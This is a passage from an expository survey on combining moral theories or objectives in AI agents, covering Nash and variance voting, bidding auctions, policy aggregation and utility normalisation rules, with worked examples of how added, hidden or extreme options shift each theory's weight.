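Nash voting made the same decisions with and without the button. A network that has learned to win doesn't waste votes opposing an action with no support. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in general but isn't always Pareto efficient, though they prove neither.

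Its main practical weakness is instability. In several experiments, the agent's behaviour kept changing during training, so Ecoffet and Lehman chose the snapshot they judged closest to an equilibrium. With two double trolley problems in a row, they could not tell whether an equilibrium existed. They also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that one theory's network could learn to create emergencies that make another theory use up its budget.

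Variance voting was more stable in practice, but it can also fail to settle. In an example by Ecoffet and Lehman, two theories have equal credence and disagree equally strongly about the first action. Each action leads down a different path to a choice on which both theories agree. On the first path, the stakes of this choice are higher for theory 2, so its variance is 1,300 and theory 1's is 1,252. Dividing by the smaller number gives theory 1 slightly larger votes, so it wins the disagreement about the first action. That sends the agent down the second path, where the theories' positions are reversed, so the agent keeps switching between the two. A policy that took each path half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman sketch an algorithm that might find it, but they did not test it.

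Random dictatorship may avoid these difficulties, since an option that is no theory's favourite can't affect the result, but it can be disastrous if the agent is able to press a doomsday button. Suppose a theory with 0.1 per cent credence favours pressing the button, and the agent draws a new dictator at every step. After a thousand steps, the probability that it has pressed the button is about 63 per cent. Drawing once for a whole policy would reduce the danger, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that deploying many separate agents would still involve many draws.

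### Repeating the trolley experiments

Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues extended Ecoffet and Lehman's code in *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adding a theory of justice that gives weight to whether people are crossing the road legally, and scenarios in which the alternative track holds a jaywalker or an animal. They found that variance voting did better than Nash voting in both single and repeated decisions. Nash voting remained insensitive to the stakes, even with more information about who would be harmed.

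The effect of a doomsday button also depends heavily on its scores, which nobody has a clear way to choose. Pradhan and colleagues keep the utilitarian score at −300 but lower the deontological score from −10 to −100. In the one-choice calculation above, the button then increases deontology's standard deviation 94-fold and utilitarianism's 54-fold. With eight people on the track, utilitarianism now needs only about 30 per cent of the credence, less than it needed without the button, so the same unused option can favour either theory.

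Whether variance voting is better also depends on what one wants from a voting method. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either algorithm for every case. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing a way to combine moral views is itself a moral decision. They also distinguish between evaluating options, deciding which are permissible and selecting one. The voting methods do all three in one step by taking the action with the highest total, so an action can win even if a theory with substantial credence forbids it.

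### Bidding for control

The recent method most similar to Nash voting works in larger environments. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) train a separate policy for each objective and let the policies bid for control of the agent. The highest bidder chooses the actions for a fixed number of steps. One version deducts a penalty from only the winner's reward, and the other deducts one from every bidder's reward.

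Each policy's bid depends on its "control gain", the difference between its expected value if it wins and if it loses. This resembles Armstrong's idea of scaling an objective by what someone would pay to take control. When only the winner pays, Shabadi and Mallik prove that the policy with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids, provided its lead and the maximum bid are large enough. When everyone pays and there are at least three policies, the one with the largest gain wins with probability 1 − *G₂*/(2*G₁*), where *G₁* is the largest gain and *G₂* the second largest. If these are 10 and 6, the probability is 70 per cent.

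The method was tested on two Atari games and on a grid world where a robot feeds cats before they wander off. The cat-feeding score is the number of requests the robot meets minus the number that expire.

| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, winner pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Auction, everyone pays | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
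| One policy trained on the total reward | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |

Deep W-learning also trains one policy per objective but uses separate networks to estimate how urgent each objective is. The last row shows the best of three reward designs for the cat task. The auction still worked with 14 cats after training with eight. Without a charge for bidding, all the policies bid too much and performance fell.

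The auction responds to the stakes, which Nash voting failed to do in a single decision, but it does so by assuming that the objectives share a common scale. Bids and rewards are in the same units, so multiplying one objective's rewards by ten makes its control gain ten times as large and lets it outbid the others. In Nash voting, the budget is separate from the rewards, so the same change has no effect. Shabadi and Mallik can assume a common scale because their objectives, such as feeding one cat or another, are all of the same kind, which is not true of utilitarianism and deontology.

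The auction doesn't solve the problem of compromise either. The agent takes the winner's preferred action, so in the double trolley problem it would push the man or do nothing. Shabadi and Mallik also note that the robot may go to one urgent cat in a corner when it could feed several less urgent ones elsewhere.

### Doing without a common scale

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, replace the rewards with rankings. They describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. All the possible policies then form a geometric shape, and a policy's rank for a given person is the share of the shape's volume that the person likes less. For example, a policy that someone prefers to 90 per cent of the volume is in that person's top tenth. This lets them apply the Borda rule, approval voting and other voting methods to whole policies.

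Changing the units of a reward does not affect these rankings. However, the volumes depend on how the designer divides the world into states and actions, which is the letterbox problem applied to policies. Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions, and someone values a policy by its probability of taking the first. A policy that takes it half the time ranks above 50 per cent of the volume. If the designer lists the second action twice, the same policy ranks above 75 per cent.

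In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) represent a situation differently for each moral theory, using numbers for utilitarianism and duties for deontology. Their planner compares sequences of actions using the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's "hypothetical retrospection", which means considering how a decision would look in hindsight under its different possible outcomes. They tested it on the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

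The credences can also change with the situation, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman kept them fixed within each episode. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how contextual factors affect the credence an agent should give to each theory. If credences can differ between actions, the agent may choose an action that scores lower than another under every theory. Suppose actions A and B score 10 and 9 under theory 1, and 1 and 0 under theory 2. If theory 1 has 10 per cent credence when the agent evaluates A and 90 per cent when it evaluates B, the weighted totals are 1.9 for A and 8.1 for B, so the agent chooses B even though A scores higher under both theories.

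Adding a constant to a theory's scores can also change the decision in this setting. If the agent first subtracts each theory's mean, A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5, so A wins. Fixed credences require only a common unit across theories, but credences that vary by action also require a common zero point.

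## When discovering or adding options changes the weights

Discovering a new extreme outcome can have the same effect as adding a doomsday button. Either one widens an objective's spread, so everything else that objective covers counts for less. Someone can exploit this without misreporting any scores, by controlling which options exist or which ones the agent knows about.

As the first section explained, a scale derived from the objectives' own scores can't be independent of irrelevant alternatives. This is because evidence about how strongly someone prefers one option to another has to come from comparisons with other options, a point Dhillon and Mertens quote in their summary. Rules differ in how much a single option can change the weights.

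### One extreme option among a hundred

Suppose one objective assigns −1 to 50 options and +1 to 49, and the agent then discovers a new option that scores 1,000. A rival objective assigns +1 to half of the hundred options and −1 to the other half, including the new one. Some of the old options score +1 on both objectives.

The first column of numbers in the table shows how much the gap between −1 and +1 shrinks on the first objective. The second shows the weight that objective needs before the agent picks the new option over one that scores +1 on both. In the last column, 901 copies of an old option that scores +1 replace the new option.

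| Rule | Ordinary gap shrinks by a factor of | Weight needed to get the extreme option | Effect of the copies on the ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 500 | 50% | none |
| Variance | 100 | 17% | grows 2.3-fold |
| MD | 21 | 4% | grows 5.3-fold |
| MADAM | 11 | 2% | grows 9.9-fold |
| Borda | no change | 67% | grows 10-fold |

The range grows from 2 to 1,001, the standard deviation from 1 to 99.5, and the mean absolute deviation from 0.99 to 10.99. The Borda gaps on the first objective stay the same because the new option ranks above all the others and so doesn't fall between any two of them.

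Among the four rules that use scores, those that best preserve the ordinary gap also give the extreme option the most influence. With MADAM, an objective with just over 2 per cent of the weight can get the new option chosen even when a rival objective puts it in the bottom half. A scale set without regard to the extreme option would give that option even more influence. A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* considered setting the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1, but worried that this could turn into a contest to think of the largest number. In the example, the new option would score about 500 on this scale, while ordinary options would run from 0 to 1.

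As with the letterboxes, adding copies of an option changes the weights under every method except range normalisation. According to *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, this advantage matters less once the options have a measure, which can also limit the damage from extremes. To keep the ordinary gap to at least half its old size, the new option's share of the measure must stay below about 3 in a million under variance normalisation, or 1 in a thousand under MADAM. Under range normalisation, a measure doesn't help, because every possible option counts in full.

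### Who gains from an extreme option

The simplest way to manipulate the weights is to add an option that nobody will choose. In an example from *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), a grant-maker with four applications divides his confidence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All species | Humans only |
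|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the fourth application, both theories have a range of 10, and with equal credence the disease programme wins under range normalisation. Adding the rat experiments increases the first theory's range to 70, so its other differences shrink to a seventh of their previous normalised size and the cash transfers win. The same change happens under variance normalisation, but under MADAM the disease programme still wins. Someone who wants the cash transfers to win therefore has a reason to submit a proposal for rat experiments that has no chance of being funded. The grant-maker can prevent this by measuring spread only over the Pareto frontier, but an option that is terrible for one objective and best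 for another would still count.

Adding an extremely good option is riskier for a rival, because the agent may choose it. A rival would prefer to add an option that the agent believes is available but can never reach.

The objective's own supplier may want to hide a discovery. A commenter on *Gains from trade* describes Alice and Bob, who each own one unit of a resource and use the mutual-worth rule, which divides each person's utility by what they would gain from controlling both units. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values his first unit as much as she does, but the next 0.9 units add only 0.1 to his utility, and any more adds nothing. Because Bob would gain only 0.1 from controlling both units, the rule multiplies his utility by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 of the two units.

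Now suppose Bob discovers that he could use both units to do something worth 3 to him. Control would now gain him 2 instead of 0.1, so the rule multiplies his utility by 0.5 instead of 10. Alice then gets both units, so Bob loses everything by revealing the new option.

A discovery is worth revealing if it raises the chance of the extreme outcome enough to make up for the influence lost over later decisions. Suppose the first objective in the hundred-option example has been winning half of its ordinary decisions, each with 2 points at stake, and expects to face a hundred more. If the discovery leaves it with almost no influence over them, it loses about 100 points. The extreme option is worth 999 points more than an ordinary good one, so the supplier should reveal the discovery if doing so raises the chance of getting that option by more than about 10 percentage points. With a thousand ordinary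 decisions to come, the loss would be about 1,000 points, and even certainty of getting the extreme option would barely make up for it.

Switching from range to MADAM changes this calculation less than the table suggests. If an objective's stakes shrink 11-fold, and its rival's stakes are uniformly distributed between zero and twice the objective's old stakes, the objective goes from winning one ordinary decision in two to winning one in 22, which is still a loss of about nine-tenths of its influence.

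Remote possibilities matter less if the agent scores policies by their expected results. If the best way of pursuing the extreme yields 1,000 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise, its expected score is 1,001*p* − 1. The range doesn't grow until *p* exceeds 0.2 per cent, and at 10 per cent it has grown 50-fold instead of 500-fold. A manipulator then has to change the agent's probabilities.

Under range normalisation, the weights also depend on the agent's beliefs about its own power. Suppose an agent has an equal share of the world's resources, about one eight-billionth, and someone persuades it that it could one day control all of them. The range of an objective that values resources at a constant rate becomes eight billion times as large, while the range of one with steeply diminishing returns might only double. If so, the first objective's influence on today's decisions falls by a factor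 of four billion relative to the second, even if the agent never gains any power.

### Rescaling as time passes

Recalculating the scales when options disappear can make an agent abandon its own plans. In an example by Armstrong, one utility function, *u*, will become 0 or 1 within a day, after which nothing can change it by more than 10^−10. Another, *v*, becomes 1 only if a person performs the same action every day for ten years, and otherwise stays at 0.

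Suppose *u* has 55 per cent of the weight and *v* has 45 per cent. On the first day, each has a range of about 1. The agent secures *u* and starts the ten-year routine, which doesn't conflict with *u*. Two days later, only 10^−10 of *u* is still at stake. If the agent recalculates the ranges, it rescales this remainder to 1, so breaking the routine to gain it scores 0.55, against 0.45 for continuing. On the original scale, the agent gives up 0.45 to gain about 6 × 10^−11.

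An agent that foresees on the first day that its weights will be recalculated has a reason to restrict its own later choices. A supplier whose objective is nearly settled has a reason to favour recalculation, because each one gives that objective full weight in choosing among the remaining options. Armstrong therefore treats normalisation as something to do once. He concedes that the choice of moment is arbitrary, even if it is an idealised starting point in the past.

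### Fixing the weights beforehand

If the agent sets its scales in advance from a prior over everything it might face, later discoveries can't change them. After that, it has no incentive to add hopeless options, and the agent in Armstrong's example keeps to its routine.

Fixing the ranges early also reverses the incentive to hide extremes. Suppose the agent fixes its ranges while it knows only the first 99 options, and the supplier then reveals the one that scores 1,000. On the fixed scale, this option beats an ordinary good option by about 500 units, while choosing it loses at most one unit on the rival objective. The agent picks it if the objective has more than about 0.2 per cent of the weight, whereas the objective would have needed half the weight if the agent had recalculated the range. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to conceal extreme goods until the scale is fixed. Only a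 prior that already gave such discoveries realistic probabilities would prevent this.

Gustafsson objects that an option the agent can no longer reach should not affect what it ought to do now. A fixed scale violates this condition, because if the option worth 1,000 entered the original calculation and then became impossible, the objective's ordinary stakes would stay 500 times smaller. But Gustafsson also argues that without comparisons between theories, an agent must either let unreachable options matter or sometimes follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory. Someone who accepts that theories are incomparable must choose between these faults, and the first seems milder because it doesn't require following such a plan.

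A related objection concerns facts about the world. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care*, Dai (2014) considers moral theories that trade votes across possible universes of different sizes. Commenting on Armstrong's 2019 essay *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Dai points out that if an agent normalises before it knows the size of the universe, it will later give total utilitarianism almost all of its effort or almost none.

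Suppose the universe can hold 10^10 lives with a probability of 99 per cent and 10^20 with a probability of 1 per cent. Total utilitarianism's expected range is then about 10^18 lives. Dividing by this range gives the theory about 100 units at stake if the universe is large, but only a hundred-millionth of a unit if it is small. A rival theory for which size is irrelevant has 1 unit at stake in either case. Before the size is known, this trade could be good by both theories' standards, because total utilitarianism prevails in the case that contains nearly all its value and the rival prevails 99 per cent of the time, although the weights look lopsided afterwards.

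Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size, which would give total utilitarianism a range of 1 in either universe. He noticed that the theory would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones. Suppose the agent has to act before it learns the size, and can either save one life if the universe is small or save a billion if it is large. The first option saves 0.99 lives in expectation and the second saves ten million. On the separate scales, however, the first option scores about a thousand times as high as the second, so the agent would choose it even if total utilitarianism were its only objective.

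A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposes a more cautious approach, which is to give each theory a share of the resources now, such as half each, and leave most of the negotiation until the problem is better understood. This works for money, which an agent can save, but not for decisions that can't wait.

### Pricing everything in a shared resource

The same commenter's proposal to give a dollar equal value on every theory also prevents manipulation through unreachable options. Discovering an option worth 1,000 doesn't change what the next dollar can achieve, unless money helps to reach that option.

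Objectives that money barely advances can get very large weights. Suppose an extra dollar reduces the chance of one lie by one in ten million. A lie under an absolute ban on lying then counts as much as ten million dollars under any other theory. The commenter found such weights less worrying than those of range normalisation, because a theory that money does not advance will probably not require any. The ban on lying could still determine every choice in which lying is an option. Using a broad basket of resources instead of money as the unit makes this less likely, but someone has to choose the basket.

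The downward spiral mentioned earlier, in which a theory's budget shrinks to nothing, depends on repeated repricing. Suppose two theories have 55 and 45 per cent of the credence, start with half the money each, and value money by the logarithm of their budget. The first repricing divides the money 55 to 45 and the second about 60 to 40. The theory with less credence has 12 per cent after ten rounds and less than 2 per cent after twenty. If the credences are equal, repricing leaves any division unchanged, so the starting budgets decide the result. An agent can stop the spiral by pricing the dollar only once, but this also fixes the weights beforehand.

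*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000) bases its scale on the whole stock of resources instead of the next dollar. Each person's weight is the inverse of the most utility they could get from everything society owns. The main axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad, whoever receives it. This scale gives some weight to people who have little use for one extra dollar but could do a great deal with a fortune. It also brings back Bob's problem, because a person who finds a new use for the whole stock gets a lower weight when any smaller amount is divided.

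### Measuring from a random dictator

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong gives up the random policy behind his preferred maximum-to-mean scale because it has no clear definition. It might mean random outputs or random outcomes, and it is unclear how to count an option that leads to twenty further choices. A random policy also includes actions that no objective would favour.

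He replaces it with a random dictatorship, a lottery over the objectives' best policies with the weights as probabilities. Each objective's scale is then

*U(its own best policy) − U(the lottery)*

Copying an option doesn't affect this scale, and neither does adding a disaster that isn't the best option under any objective. The agent uses the lottery only to set scales, so it can still choose a compromise. In Armstrong's example, each of *n* objectives assigns 1 to its own top option, ½ to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. With ten objectives, the second choice totals 5 and each top option totals 1.

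Discovering an extremely good option can still shrink the normalised gap between ordinary options. Suppose the objective from the hundred-option example has half the weight, and the other objective's best option scores −1 on it. Before the discovery, the objective's best score is 1 and the lottery averages 0. Afterwards, the best score is 1,000 and the lottery averages 499.5. The difference between the best score and the average has grown from 1 to 500.5, so the gap between ordinary options shrinks about 500-fold, as it does under range normalisation.

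Armstrong also worries that the scale counts weights twice. With two objectives, the lottery is closer to the heavier objective's best policy, which gives that objective a smaller spread and so a larger scaled utility. The agent then multiplies this by the weight. If *p* is the first objective's weight and the gap between the two best policies is the same under both objectives, their relative influence is *p*² to (1 − *p*)². A split of 90 to 10 becomes 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The same happens if nine out of ten equally weighted objectives agree. Multiplying by the square root of the weight, as Armstrong suggests, would reduce the ratio to 27 to 1, but splitting an objective into two identical halves would then raise its influence by 41 per cent.

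A commenter on the essay suggests that suppliers who can choose which policy to enter in the lottery might sabotage each other, giving up a little of their own objective's influence to inflate another's scale. Suppose two equally weighted objectives each score their own favourite policy 1 and the other's favourite 0, so both have a scale of 0.5. The second supplier instead enters a policy worth 0.99 to the second objective and −99 to the first. The first objective's scale grows to 50, which cuts its influence to a hundredth, while the second objective loses only about 1 per cent of its influence. The second supplier risks little by doing this, because the agent never holds the lottery.

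Suppliers can also collude. Suppose there are three equally weighted objectives, and each one's favourite policy is worth nothing to the other two. Each objective then has a scale of two-thirds. If two suppliers both enter a policy worth 0.9 to each of their objectives, the scales of those two objectives fall to 0.4 and their influence rises by two-thirds.

The agent could prevent this by working out each objective's best policy from its reported scores, so that sabotage would again require false reports. This fails when an objective has several best policies. An absolute ban on lying rates all honest policies equally, including one that lets ten million people die. If the agent uses that policy as the ban's best policy, utilitarianism's scale expands to include ten million deaths. Picking at random among the honest policies would bring back the random policy that Armstrong was trying to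 avoid.
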